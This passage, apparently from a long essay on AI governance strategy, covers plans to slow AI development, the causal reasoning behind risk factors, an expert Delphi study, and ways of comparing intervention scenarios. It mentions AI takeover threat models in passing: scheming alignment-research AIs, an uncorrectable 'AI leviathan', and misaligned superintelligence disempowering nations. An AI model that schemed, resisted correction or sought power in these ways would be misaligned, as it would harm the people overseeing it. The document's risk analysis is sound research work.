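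One commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* had the opposite doubt, and didn't believe that millions of systems as good as the best human experts could work for years without somebody producing superintelligence. In the scenario, preventing that depends heavily on slowing improvements in algorithms. The authors want most progress to come from more computing power, because nobody can make people forget an algorithm once it is public. They expect research transparency to help, since a company that has to publish its discoveries can't profit much from them. Krier objected that this would destroy the incentive to innovate, which the authors said was the purpose.

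However, transparency also spreads whatever researchers do discover. Davidson points out that companies may go on researching algorithms that regulators won't let them use. Over the years, this would build up a public stock of forbidden methods that a cheat could apply immediately. One author has said the plan could work with less transparency. But if companies could keep their methods secret again, they would have a reason to race for better ones, and regulators would have to hold them back in some other way. The AI Futures Project lists as an open question how restricting large experiments would affect software progress, and says that if such restrictions don't work, governments may have to limit total computing power.

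### Stopping altogether

The scenario also describes Plan S, an indefinite halt to the development of more capable AI. Kokotajlo's main objection is that the halt wouldn't last, and that the race would resume at full speed when it broke down. He also worries that a secret project would eventually get ahead during a complete halt, whereas under Plan A the legal projects could speed up to stay ahead of it. A halt would also forgo the enormous benefits of expert-level AI.

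Some readers have answered the first objection by proposing that governments also destroy many of the existing chips, the most advanced chip factories and the machines that equip them. If the agreement then failed, nobody could restart the race until the industry had rebuilt itself, which would take years. This would also avoid Davidson's problem, because there would be no stock of unused data centres. It would be very expensive, but governments determined enough to carry out Plan A might be determined enough to do this too.

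A member of the AI Futures Project thought the proposal might be as good as Plan A or better. The main worry was that 100,000 hidden chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has vastly more, but could give it a large one in a world that had destroyed nearly all its chips. A secret project using the hidden chips might spend the 2030s improving its algorithms while negotiations about how to restart AI safely dragged on. But its chips would wear out, and it would struggle to replace them.

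Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could sustain such agreements for decades. If even a ten-year slowdown turned out to require trusting China not to cheat, he would want a faster plan than the one he published.

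## When a factor in a story is a cause of lower risk

In Plan A, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's chips, and the world later gets through the arrival of superintelligence without a catastrophe. A reader could take any of three claims about the agreement from this:

1. It appears in a story that ends well.
2. Worlds with such an agreement end well more often than worlds without one.
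3. Bringing such an agreement about would make a good ending more likely.

Anyone can check whether a factor appears in a success story, but that tells us little about whether the factor reduces risk. Electricity appears in every success story, and in every failure story too. Knowing that a factor is more common in worlds that go well would help someone predict the outcome, but it is only a correlation. A government deciding whether to spend years negotiating a treaty needs to know whether the treaty would lower the risk, and a correlation can mislead it in either direction. Worlds with a treaty might have gone well without one. Or governments might take emergency powers over AI only in the most dangerous worlds, and those worlds could fail more often than others even if the powers helped, just as people in hospital die more often than people at home.

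The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps correlation and causation apart. P(success | F) is the probability of success in worlds where the factor F occurs, for whatever reason. P(success | do(F)) is the probability of success if somebody brings F about from outside, without changing anything that doesn't depend on F. The causal effect of F is then

P(success | do(F)) − P(success | do(not F)).

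A factor reduces risk, in the causal sense, if this difference is positive. When success simply means avoiding catastrophe, raising the probability of success by 10 percentage points lowers the risk by 10 points.

### A treaty and the concern behind it

An example with invented numbers shows how far apart the correlation and the effect can be. Suppose international concern about AI is high with probability 0.4. Governments sign a treaty with probability 0.7 if concern is high, but only 0.1 if it is low. When concern is high, the probability of success is 0.7 with a treaty and 0.6 without one. When concern is low, it is 0.3 with a treaty and 0.2 without. In 1,000 such worlds, the average results would be:

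| Concern | Treaty | Worlds | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 280 | 196 |
| High | No | 120 | 72 |
| Low | Yes | 60 | 18 |
| Low | No | 540 | 108 |

If we gave all 1,000 worlds a treaty without changing how concerned anybody is, the probability of success would be 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46. If we gave none of them a treaty, it would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. The treaty therefore adds 10 percentage points to the probability of success.

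Simply comparing the worlds with a treaty to the worlds without one would greatly overstate the effect of treaties. Of the 340 worlds with a treaty, 214 succeed (63%), compared with 180 of the 660 without one (27%). The difference is 36 percentage points, more than three times the effect. Comparing successes with failures is no better. Treaties occur in 54% of the successes (214 of 394) and only 21% of the failures (126 of 606), so an author who made this comparison would probably conclude that treaties matter enormously.

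The gap arises because concern causes both treaties and success. Concern is high in 82% of the worlds with a treaty but in only 18% of those without one, a difference of 64 points. High concern also adds 40 points to the probability of success whether or not there is a treaty, perhaps because worried governments regulate their own companies and pay for safety research. The difference in concern therefore adds about 26 points (0.64 × 40), and the treaty's own effect of 10 points brings the total to 36.

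The same point in symbols, with T for the treaty and c for the level of concern, is that

P(success | do(T)) = Σ P(success | T, c) × P(c),

whereas

P(success | T) = Σ P(success | T, c) × P(c | T).

The effect and the simple comparison are both averages over the two levels of concern. The effect weights each level by how common it is across all worlds, while the simple comparison weights it by how common it is among worlds with a treaty.

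In this example, even a treaty that had no effect would appear to help. If the probability of success were 0.6 under high concern and 0.2 under low concern, with or without a treaty, 53% of the worlds with a treaty would succeed, compared with 27% of the worlds without one. Even if the treaty lowered the probability of success by 10 percentage points at both levels of concern, 43% of the worlds with a treaty would succeed, still more than the 27% without one.

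If the level of concern in each world is known, we can correct the comparison by looking at high-concern and low-concern worlds separately. This removes the bias only if concern is the only common cause of the treaty and the outcome. If competent governments are more likely both to sign treaties and to handle AI well, some bias remains. Separating worlds by the wrong factor can also introduce a new error. For example, if the treaty reduces risk by leading to better inspections, comparing only worlds with equally good inspections would hide that benefit.

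The calculation is also relevant to what an author should recommend. Raising concern from low to high would increase the probability of success from 0.21 to 0.67, a gain of 46 points. Only 6 of those points come from the extra treaties, and the other 40 come from concern's other effects. In this world, concern therefore matters more than the treaty, although an author would naturally put the treaty at the centre of the story because it is more visible. That doesn't settle which one to campaign for, because it may be that nobody knows how to raise concern, and concern produced by a publicity campaign might not have the same effects as concern produced by a lethal accident.

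The treaty raises a similar difficulty, because do(treaty) doesn't specify how the treaty comes about, and this could matter a lot. In the example, a treaty adds 10 points even when governments are unconcerned. In reality, a government that signed in return for a trade concession might never enforce the terms. If treaties did nothing in worlds with low concern, the average effect would fall from 10 points to 4. A campaigner also can't choose whether there is a treaty. A campaign that raised the chance of a treaty by 5 points would add half a point to the probability of success, assuming the extra treaties worked as well as the average one.

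### Necessary and sufficient factors

A factor is necessary for success if no world succeeds without it, and sufficient if every world that has it succeeds. In 2025, Hobbhahn gave two minimum requirements: the first AI to speed up alignment research isn't scheming, and its weights are secure. These come close to claims of necessity. Few people would make such a strong claim about independent audits. The world might survive without audits if alignment is easy, and it might not survive even with them if officials ignore a bad report. Audits can still look necessary in a single story if its author describes only one way to stop a dangerous system.

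The philosopher J. L. Mackie described such factors more usefully in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). When investigators say that a short circuit caused a house fire, they mean that the short circuit, together with flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler, was enough to start the fire, and that the other conditions wouldn't have been enough without it. This can be true even though some short circuits don't start fires and some fires start in other ways. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

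Audits could be an INUS condition of success in the same way. Suppose the world is safe if auditors examine every dangerous system before anyone uses it, their tests reveal the danger, and an official with the power to keep the system switched off does so. Audits alone aren't enough, but without them the good tests and the powerful official would achieve nothing, because nobody would run the tests. The combination is unnecessary if a moratorium would also have kept the world safe.

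An author can test this by deleting the factor, keeping everything that doesn't depend on it, and working out how the story would then go. If the story still reaches its end state, the factor wasn't necessary to that route. The Apollo story of 2022 might well reach its end state without red teams.

Passing this test shows less than it might seem to, because the author also decides what happens after the deletion. Mackie later described a deeper problem with his own definition. Factory hooters in Manchester sound at the end of the working day, and shortly afterwards workers in London go home. One can combine the hooters with other facts to make a sufficient condition for the Londoners' departure, with the hooters as a necessary part. But the hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave. The time of day causes both events, much as concern causes both the treaty and much of the success in the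 example above. To rule out such cases, one has to ask what would happen if somebody silenced the hooters.

Mackie's conditions are also all or nothing, whereas most claims about AI policy are claims about odds. Pearl defined two probabilities that make necessity and sufficiency matters of degree. Applied to audits, they are:

- the probability of necessity, which is the chance that a world that had audits and succeeded would have failed without them
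- the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a world that had no audits and failed would have succeeded with them

A historian asking how much credit auditors deserved for a successful transition would want the probability of necessity. The probability of sufficiency is more relevant to someone who is sure the present course leads to disaster and wonders whether audits would be enough to prevent it. A legislator who doesn't know how things will turn out needs the causal effect.

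Suppose 100 worlds would produce 50 successes if all of them had audits and 40 if none did, and that audits never turn a success into a failure. Then 40 worlds succeed either way, 10 succeed only with audits, and 50 fail either way. If a lottery decides which worlds get audits, the probability of necessity is 20%, because 10 of the 50 worlds that succeed with audits would fail without them. The probability of sufficiency is about 17%, because 10 of the 60 worlds that fail without audits would succeed with them. If treaties also never turn a success into a failure, only 34 of the 214 successful worlds with a treaty in the earlier example, or 16%, owed their success to it.

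This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that audits never do harm, which could easily be false. An audit might reassure people about a dangerous system, or delay a careful company until a reckless one overtakes it. If audits rescued 25 worlds and ruined 15, there would still be 50 successes with audits and 40 without, but the probability of necessity would be 50% and the probability of sufficiency about 42%. Even a perfect experiment that assigned audits to worlds at random couldn't distinguish this case from the one in which audits never do harm, because nobody can see the same world both with and without audits. Statements such as "audits saved us" therefore need more evidence than statements about the average effect of audits.

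### Risk factors and security factors

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* defines an existential risk factor as something that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and an existential security factor as something that decreases it (summarized in the EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*). *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses a slightly wider definition, in which a risk factor can also weaken humanity's ability to respond to a catastrophe. Its example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push countries to develop or use weapons that do.

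The catalysts of 2022 are close relatives of security factors, with the difference that people have to be able to bring a catalyst about.

Ord took the idea from global health. Researchers there divide ill health by its direct causes, such as cancer and heart disease, but they also ask how much ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Smoking contributes to several diseases, so its share of the total cuts across the other categories. Ord proposed the same comparison for existential risk. If X is an existential catastrophe and f is the level of a risk factor, such as the likelihood of great-power war, the factor's contribution is

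P(X | f at its present level) − P(X | f at its lowest level).

Ord suggests that eliminating great-power war might remove as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century. He puts the total risk at about one in six, so this would be a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points, which he thinks is more than all natural risks combined.

The comparison with smoking only makes sense if one reads these probabilities as the results of an intervention. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, a forum exchange, shows that if Y is a risk factor for X whenever P(X | Y) > P(X), then X is also a risk factor for Y, because P(Y | X) > P(Y) whenever the first inequality holds. In the treaty example, knowing that a world has a treaty raises the probability of success from 39% to 63%, and knowing that a world succeeds raises the probability that it had a treaty from 34% to 54%. Both are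 increases by a factor of 1.6. A definition based only on correlation would therefore make success a "security factor" for treaties, even though the treaty comes first.

A reply in the same exchange draws on Pearl to argue that causation comes from the distinction between what somebody manipulates and what changes as a result. It adds that what counts as a factor depends on the framing. Someone working on biological risks will probably treat great-power conflict as an outside influence, while a diplomat trying to prevent a nuclear war might treat bioterrorism as one.

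Ord's measure also has a practical limit, because it gives the benefit of removing a factor completely, and nobody can abolish great-power war. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post, criticizes the book for making hardly any effort to estimate how tractable the risks are, although Ord agrees that tractability matters for setting priorities. A factor might contribute a lot of risk but be almost impossible to change, while a single new law might be enough to change a less important one.

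### Where the numbers could come from

Nobody can compare many transitions to TAI, some with treaties and some without, so anyone estimating a factor's effect has to do it indirectly.

One approach is to break a factor's influence into separate paths and estimate each step. The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) does this for the factor Ord used as his example. It considers three kinds of path: tension between great powers could make other risks worse without a war, a war could cause a catastrophe directly, or a war could leave civilisation too weak to survive a later disaster. It estimates about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a 1–2% chance of an existential disaster resulting from such a war.

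This is close to what Ord's figures imply, but poppinfresh knew Ord's book, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The estimates also depend on a few uncertain judgements. poppinfresh started from an earlier estimate that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter. Because scientists dispute the research behind that estimate, poppinfresh thought something like 5% was more reasonable, which more than halves the risk along that path. Errors like this multiply, so if each estimate on a four-step path is twice as high as it should be, the final figure is sixteen times too high. poppinfresh says the numbers aren't very robust and that further research could change some of them tenfold.

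The numerical model leaves out the path through tension because poppinfresh was too uncertain about it. Tense relations could obstruct treaties and speed up the development of dangerous weapons. But they could also lead countries to develop better defences, and to adopt such different policies that they don't all make the same mistake. Tension without a war could therefore raise or lower risk.

*A critique of The Precipice* questions numbers of this sort more generally. In its view, Ord reached his probabilities through intuition, general knowledge and conversations with experts. It cites research in which experts on politics and economics often predicted events less well than simple rules did. Election forecasters can at least learn from their mistakes, but nobody gets that kind of feedback on existential catastrophes, and the critics found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than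 about five years ahead. They disagreed about whether an unreliable number is better than none. That probably depends on how the number is used. A rough estimate can still show that one path matters a hundred times more than another, but it can't support a choice between two measures that differ by a factor of two.

Tabletop exercises are another possible source of evidence. The AI Futures Project's games went better when they started from an agreement like Plan A. The organisers imposed the agreement, so it wasn't only the more worried players who got one, which makes the games closer to an intervention than a comparison of real countries would be. But players who are told that two governments have already agreed to slow down also learn that those governments are worried, so the games don't separate the effect of the agreement from the effect of the concern.

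### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify the difference that safety measures make. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but experts estimated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

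For each risk, the experts distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are doing but add no new measures specifically against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address those risks.

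Mean severity was lower with mitigations for all 24 risks. It fell by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, with a median fall of 0.44. The chance of catastrophic harm fell most for risks that started high:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points |
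| Competitive dynamics, or racing between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 points |

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigations, five remained above 10%, including power centralisation and inequality, and none fell below 5%.

This is better evidence in one respect than a count of how often treaties appear in stories, because the experts compared the same risk over the same period with and without extra effort. That is roughly the comparison the do-notation describes. However, some experts may have treated the effort as a clue about the world instead of an intervention in it. An expert who pictures governments making sensible, cost-effective efforts on AI may also picture governments that are more competent in general, which would probably handle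 many other things better too.

Even if every expert avoided this mistake, the result would be the effect of a whole package of mitigations, and nobody knows which ones. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description short because they worried that details such as a specific budget would mean little to the experts but still influence their answers. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One might have been thinking of audits and better security, and another of liability law and limits on computing power. We can't tell from an average over these packages whether audits contributed none of the 10-point fall for dangerous capabilities or nearly all of it.

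The researchers also did not ask the experts which mitigations would work. The experts may have predicted larger falls for the worst risks because they think these risks are easier to reduce, or because they know of measures already under way. The falls may also be larger because a probability of 21% has more room to fall than one of 8%. The researchers point out that their design can't separate these explanations. A donor therefore shouldn't take a large fall as evidence that a risk is a good place to spend money.

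To isolate the effect of audits, a researcher would have to specify a package of measures exactly and ask about it with and without audits. That comparison would give the effect of audits when combined with the other measures, which might be quite different from their effect alone. Three measures make 2³ = 8 possible packages, which a panel could probably assess for one or two risks, but ten measures make 1,024. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and tractable the mitigations are. Even a study of only a few mitigations would be more useful for this purpose than another ranking of risks.

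The probabilities in the table may also be too high. The experts specialized in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers cite evidence that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. If the true probabilities were half as large in both scenarios, the fall for dangerous capabilities would be about 5 percentage points instead of 10.

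"Catastrophic" here also includes events much less severe than an existential catastrophe, such as those causing more than a million deaths or financial losses above $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. Measures that prevent many $100 billion losses might do little to prevent an AI takeover, so the 10-point falls can't be used to estimate a catalyst's effect on the risk that success stories are about.

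### From a mechanism to an effect

A story can supply a proposed mechanism, an account of how the factor would change what people do and how that would prevent a catastrophe. Without one, it is hard to know what to measure. A story can also reveal a common cause that would spoil a simple comparison. For example, an author who explains why two governments signed a treaty has to mention that they were frightened, and a reader can then ask what else frightened governments would have done.

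Identifying one way a factor affects risk doesn't show whether it raises or lowers risk overall, because it may have the opposite effect in other ways. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways existing AI could add to existential risk. For instance, a growing sense that countries are in an AI arms race could discourage cooperation and safety precautions, regardless of who is ahead. They say that AI could also help humanity deal with existential risks, but their paper doesn't aim to weigh the harms against the benefits. Even if AI adds to risk in all the ways they describe, it could still reduce the total risk.

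A story also can't show how large the effect is. In the earlier audit example, companies showed the auditors half of their dangerous systems, and the law stopped 20% of all such systems. Suppose each world contains one dangerous system, which causes a catastrophe in 30% of worlds if nobody stops it. The law would then reduce the risk from 30% to 24%. If companies showed the auditors only a tenth of the dangerous systems, the law would stop 4% of them, and the risk would fall to 28.8%. In both cases, an author could write the same scene, in which an auditor finds a hidden danger in time.

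## Comparing stories to choose interventions

An author can learn more about a factor by putting it into several stories with different backgrounds and asking whether each story goes better, worse or no differently than it would have without the factor. This still relies on the author's judgement, but it makes clear which conditions the factor's effect depends on.

The AI company Anthropic has done something like this for its own research, in a document that Convergence Analysis discusses. Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios for how hard it is to make AI safe, and two kinds of work: techniques for making systems safer, and ways of finding out how safe they are. The techniques help in the optimistic and intermediate scenarios but can't solve the problem in the pessimistic one. Better ways of finding out how safe a system is would help in all three. Anthropic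 could use them to confirm that its systems are safe if safety is easy, or to convince others that safety is practically impossible if that turns out to be true.

### Wei Dai's five stories

Dai's collection of 2019 was an early comparison of this kind. It covers five stories, each named after the AI in it:

- **Sovereign singleton:** an autonomous, superhuman AI takes over the world and runs it according to human values.
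- **Pivotal tool:** people use an AI for one limited but decisive act, after which it stops and waits for instructions.
- **Corrigible contender:** an AI with no long-term goals of its own does what its users currently want, and competes successfully with other people's AIs, including any unaligned ones.
- **Interim quality-of-life improver:** the world powers agree to limit AI while researchers work on safety. Meanwhile, people use safer, less capable systems to cure diseases, for example. This is Dai's version of Shah's story.
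- **Research assistant:** a project that is ahead of its competitors uses AI to extend its lead, which prepares the way for one of the other stories.

Dai then compared what the stories need:

| | Sovereign singleton | Pivotal tool | Corrigible contender | Interim improver | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of the AI | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Difficulty of making it safe | Very high | Medium | High | Low | Low |
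| Reliance on human safety | Low | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Capability lead over competitors | High | High | None | None | Low |
| Can afford safety measures that reduce capability | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Some |
| Strong global coordination | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Controlled access to the AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose researchers discover a training method that makes AI much safer but 30% less capable. A project with a large lead could use it, and so could projects in a world where a treaty holds everyone back. In the contender story, the method would probably be useless, because anyone who adopted it would fall behind those who didn't. Dai's table shows this difference, whereas a list of helpful factors for each story would include "better training methods" every time.

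Readers disagreed about the row on human safety, which covers how much a story depends on people's judgement and values holding up. For example, AI could give people new powers faster than their moral judgement could adapt, or produce philosophical arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. One reader thought the pivotal tool should have a low rating because they pictured highly competent and careful people building it and using it to prevent these problems. Another replied that the story would still depend on those people just as much. The first reader was considering how likely people are to fail, but the row is about what happens if they do.

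The reply seems right, since a bridge that hangs from one cable relies on it completely, however strong the cable is. But somebody choosing between the stories also needs to know how strong the factors they rely on are, and the table doesn't show that. The table also doesn't define human safety, which the first reader said made that row impossible to fill in. Another comment suggested lowering the contender's rating to medium, since its AI could act on what its users would want after reflection and not only on what they tell it.

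Another reader thought that safety research was so early that most technical work could contribute to most of the stories. Dai partly agreed, but answered that particular stories motivate a lot of research. For example, work on safe oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions, mainly supports the pivotal tool story.

### Three theories of victory

In its later post, Convergence Analysis compares three whole strategies. The first is a moratorium on AI beyond some threshold. The second is an "AI leviathan", the AI-backed enforcement agency that might be impossible to correct. The third is defensive acceleration, Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin's idea of keeping defensive uses of advanced AI permanently ahead of offensive ones.

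A moratorium would need unprecedented global coordination and tight control over computing power. The post describes the success of nuclear non-proliferation as somewhat encouraging, but notes that the world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that no single bomb threatened everyone. AI also has enormous peaceful uses, so countries would give up much more by not building it than by forgoing nuclear weapons.

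A leviathan could enforce a moratorium that countries wouldn't keep voluntarily. According to Convergence Analysis, it isn't worth building if the first transformative system is more likely to pursue bad goals than a moratorium is to succeed without it. This seems to compare the wrong probabilities, because the chance of bad goals should be compared with the chance that the moratorium fails. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first system has bad goals and a 20% chance that an ordinary moratorium would hold. Under that rule, the leviathan wouldn't be worth building, although it could succeed up to 70% of the time and the moratorium would fail 80% of the time. Even the corrected comparison is too favourable to the leviathan, since an AI with good goals could still enforce its designers' mistakes forever, and the world might survive a failed moratorium.

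Defensive acceleration would keep more options open, because no technology is permanently off-limits. But profit-seeking companies won't necessarily build defences first, so governments would have to fund defensive research and perhaps ban some offensive technologies. It is often unclear in advance which technologies will mainly help defenders. Convergence Analysis suggests that this strategy might work better alongside a moratorium than alone.

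A moratorium would be impossible to enforce without something like government tracking of every advanced chip. Under a leviathan, tracking could help the enforcer find rival projects, but it might also help the first government to build a leviathan keep everyone else out. Tracking could help or hinder defensive acceleration, because it would make chips harder to get for attackers but might also do so for the many small firms developing defences, depending on how officials ran the system.

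Convergence Analysis doesn't choose between the three strategies. When none is clearly best, it prefers interventions that support several, because these leave more choices for later. It says that raising public awareness of AI risk and making AI governance organisations more capable might do this. If few or no such interventions exist, it suggests going "all in" on one strategy or a few compatible ones.

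These examples also show a weakness of the rule, which is that an intervention can pass either because it is useful everywhere or because nobody has specified it well enough to see where it would do harm. Both examples are so general that it's hard to imagine a strategy they couldn't support, but they are a long way from preventing any particular catastrophe, since a better organisation still has to decide what to do.

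### Why security helps almost everywhere and an American lead doesn't

Delaney and colleagues compare nine strategic visions, which differ in government involvement, the centralisation of AI development, and relations between countries. They rate each vision red, yellow or green for feasibility and for its effect on three risks: takeover by misaligned AI, war caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. They acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. Rating the risks separately is useful because a single national project might reduce the danger of a careless race and still make it easier for a few people to take control.

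They then ask which policy objectives supporters of each vision should want. The choice of vision depends on cruxes, which are uncertain questions such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change the balance between countries. Two people who disagree about a policy can therefore check whether their disagreement comes from one of these questions.

Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable in almost all of the visions, probably because theft can undo a careful developer's lead or shared rules. Controlled access also appears in four of Dai's five stories, so it is even odder that the 2022 table left out information security.

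The value of widening the American lead over China depends more on the choice of vision. Delaney and colleagues judge a wider lead less valuable in visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a memo on whether countries could deter one another from building superintelligence, helps to explain why. Once one country automates AI research, a small lead could grow rapidly, and that country could then interfere with its rivals' projects and build up a decisive military advantage. People who want the United States to have that advantage will welcome a bigger lead, but those who hope for stable deterrence will worry about how China would react. A lead also does nothing by itself to align the AI, and according to the memo, a misaligned American superintelligence could disempower both countries.

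Better security also helps some visions somewhat more than others. If American companies stop Chinese spies from copying their methods, the American lead will probably grow, so better security could also upset a balance of power. A supporter of Plan A would also want companies to publish their research methods while protecting the trained systems. "Better cybersecurity" is therefore a safer recommendation if it specifies what companies should secure.

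The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has applied a strict version of this approach to European policy. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policy options that each perform well in all five of its AI scenarios. CFG also assessed how urgent, politically tractable, and difficult to implement each option was. The 2022 catalyst table doesn't include these assessments.

However, CFG used the same scenarios to find the options and to test them. If all five scenarios share a mistaken assumption, an option that depends on that assumption could pass every test. An easy way to reduce this problem would be to choose the options using four scenarios and then test them in a fifth that somebody else wrote.

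### Helping in most stories or helping most

The rule "prefer what helps in most stories" can choose the worse intervention even when we know all the relevant numbers. Suppose alignment is easy with probability 0.5, moderately hard with probability 0.4 and very hard with probability 0.1. Two interventions change the chance of success by these invented amounts, in percentage points:

| | Easy (0.5) | Medium (0.4) | Hard (0.1) | Expected gain |
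|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention A | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 |
| Intervention B | 0 | +5 | −2 | 1.8 |

The expected gain of B is 0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.8. B adds almost twice as much as A to the overall chance of success, even though A helps in all three stories and B helps in only one and does harm in another. B might be a government programme that pays for safety research on the most advanced systems. It would add nothing if alignment were easy, and if alignment were very hard, it might only make people confident enough to continue.

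A count ignores both the size of each effect and the likelihood of each story. The number of stories also depends partly on arbitrary choices about how to write them. Dai left out two recombinations, the sovereign contender and the corrigible singleton, partly for lack of space. Including them would change the totals for most rows, but not the actual risk. In the example above, an author could split the medium case into three stories, with different companies in the lead. B would then help in three stories out of five without any change in its effect.

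The stories may also differ in how acceptable they are. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers several trajectories, including light-touch regulation much like today's and a world in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. It finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then use it. Readers who agree should judge a policy mainly by whether it makes that outcome more likely, rather than by how many of the other trajectories it improves.

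A table that shows the best strategy under each set of conditions can mislead people in a similar way. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses such a table to compare three strategies, and cooperative development often wins when alignment is easy. Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is easy, and that cooperation beats a moratorium by 2 points if alignment is easy but loses by 20 points if alignment is hard. Someone who picked the winner under the most likely conditions would choose cooperation, but the moratorium has the higher expected value, because 0.3 × 20 is 6 and 0.7 × 2 is 1.4.

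Still, there are good reasons to prefer A in many real decisions, most obviously that nobody knows the probabilities. If the chance of easy alignment stays at 0.5, B has the higher expected gain only if the chance of very hard alignment is below about 21%. Many researchers would put it higher. At 30%, B's expected gain falls to 0.4 points, while A's stays at 1.0.

The effects are also uncertain. If B adds 3 points in the medium case instead of 5, the two interventions have the same expected gain. This uncertainty matters because people who compare many proposals tend to choose the ones whose benefits they have overestimated. A claimed gain of 5 points in one set of circumstances deserves more suspicion than a gain of 1 point that several independent arguments support.

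Rules more cautious than expected value also lead to different choices. Someone who wants the best worst case will choose A, because A never scores below +1, while B can score −2. Someone who wants to limit regret, meaning the difference between the result of their choice and the best result they could have had, will choose B. A falls 4 points short of the best option if alignment turns out to be moderately hard, while B never falls more than 3 points short.

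The case for one intervention is much stronger if the alternative is hard to reverse. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* recommends cooperative development as a default partly for this reason. Governments that start with cooperation can later tighten controls into a moratorium. Leaving a moratorium might be more dangerous if chips have kept improving during it, since researchers could suddenly run new algorithms on much faster hardware.

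People may also be able to learn how hard alignment is before they choose. They would then choose B only in the medium case and A in the other two, for an expected gain of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 for choosing B now. Resolving the crux would therefore be worth 0.8 points, nearly as much as A itself, provided that it didn't delay B until too late. Convergence Analysis says that a good theory of victory may be a set of conditionals like this, with a different strategy for each scenario.

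A field doesn't have to choose just one intervention. If a hundred organisations work on AI risk, some can work on B while others work on A. Robustness matters more for a government that can pass only one major law on AI than for a donor who supports thirty projects.

### Scenario discovery

In all of these comparisons, somebody chose a few stories and then looked for policies that do well in them. In scenario discovery, which Bryant and Lempert described in 2010, researchers instead start with a policy and use a computer to search for the circumstances in which it fails. These circumstances become the scenarios. Researchers have applied the method to water management and climate policy, among other things.

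*Scenario discovery*, an online guide, explains how the method works. Researchers first need a computer model that connects the policy to its consequences. They run it with many combinations of assumptions, often thousands, because they don't know which assumptions are true. They set a threshold for success and label each run a success or a failure. Then an algorithm looks for a simple description of the runs that interest them.

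A common choice is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which looks for "boxes", or ranges of assumptions in which most of the runs are failures. It starts with one box that contains every run, then repeatedly cuts off the thin slice whose removal most increases the proportion of failures among the remaining runs. Another algorithm builds a decision tree, which sorts the runs with a series of yes-or-no questions.

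Researchers judge a box by its coverage, density and interpretability. Coverage is the proportion of all interesting runs that fall inside the box, and density is the proportion of runs inside the box that are interesting. A box is interpretable if people can understand it, which usually means it restricts only a few assumptions.

The audit law from earlier is simple enough to work through by hand. The share of dangerous systems that it stops is the share that companies show to auditors, times the share of these that auditors recognise, times the share of bad reports that officials act on. With 50%, 80% and 50%, the law stopped 20%. Let each share instead be 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, which gives 5³ = 125 runs, and say that the law succeeds if it stops at least half of the dangerous systems. It succeeds in only 11 runs, so it's easier here to look for boxes that contain the successes:

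| Condition on all three shares | Runs in the box | Successes | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | 125 | 11 | 9% | 100% |
| Each at least 60% | 27 | 11 | 41% | 100% |
| Each at least 80% | 8 | 8 | 100% | 73% |

The largest box includes every success but isn't informative. The smallest box contains only successes but leaves out three, each with two shares at 100% and the other at 60%. An official who wanted a reliable rule would probably use the smallest box and aim for 80% on all three shares. The law also fails in every run where any share is 40% or less, however high the others are. A government that spent its whole budget on better tests would therefore gain very little if companies hid most of their systems.

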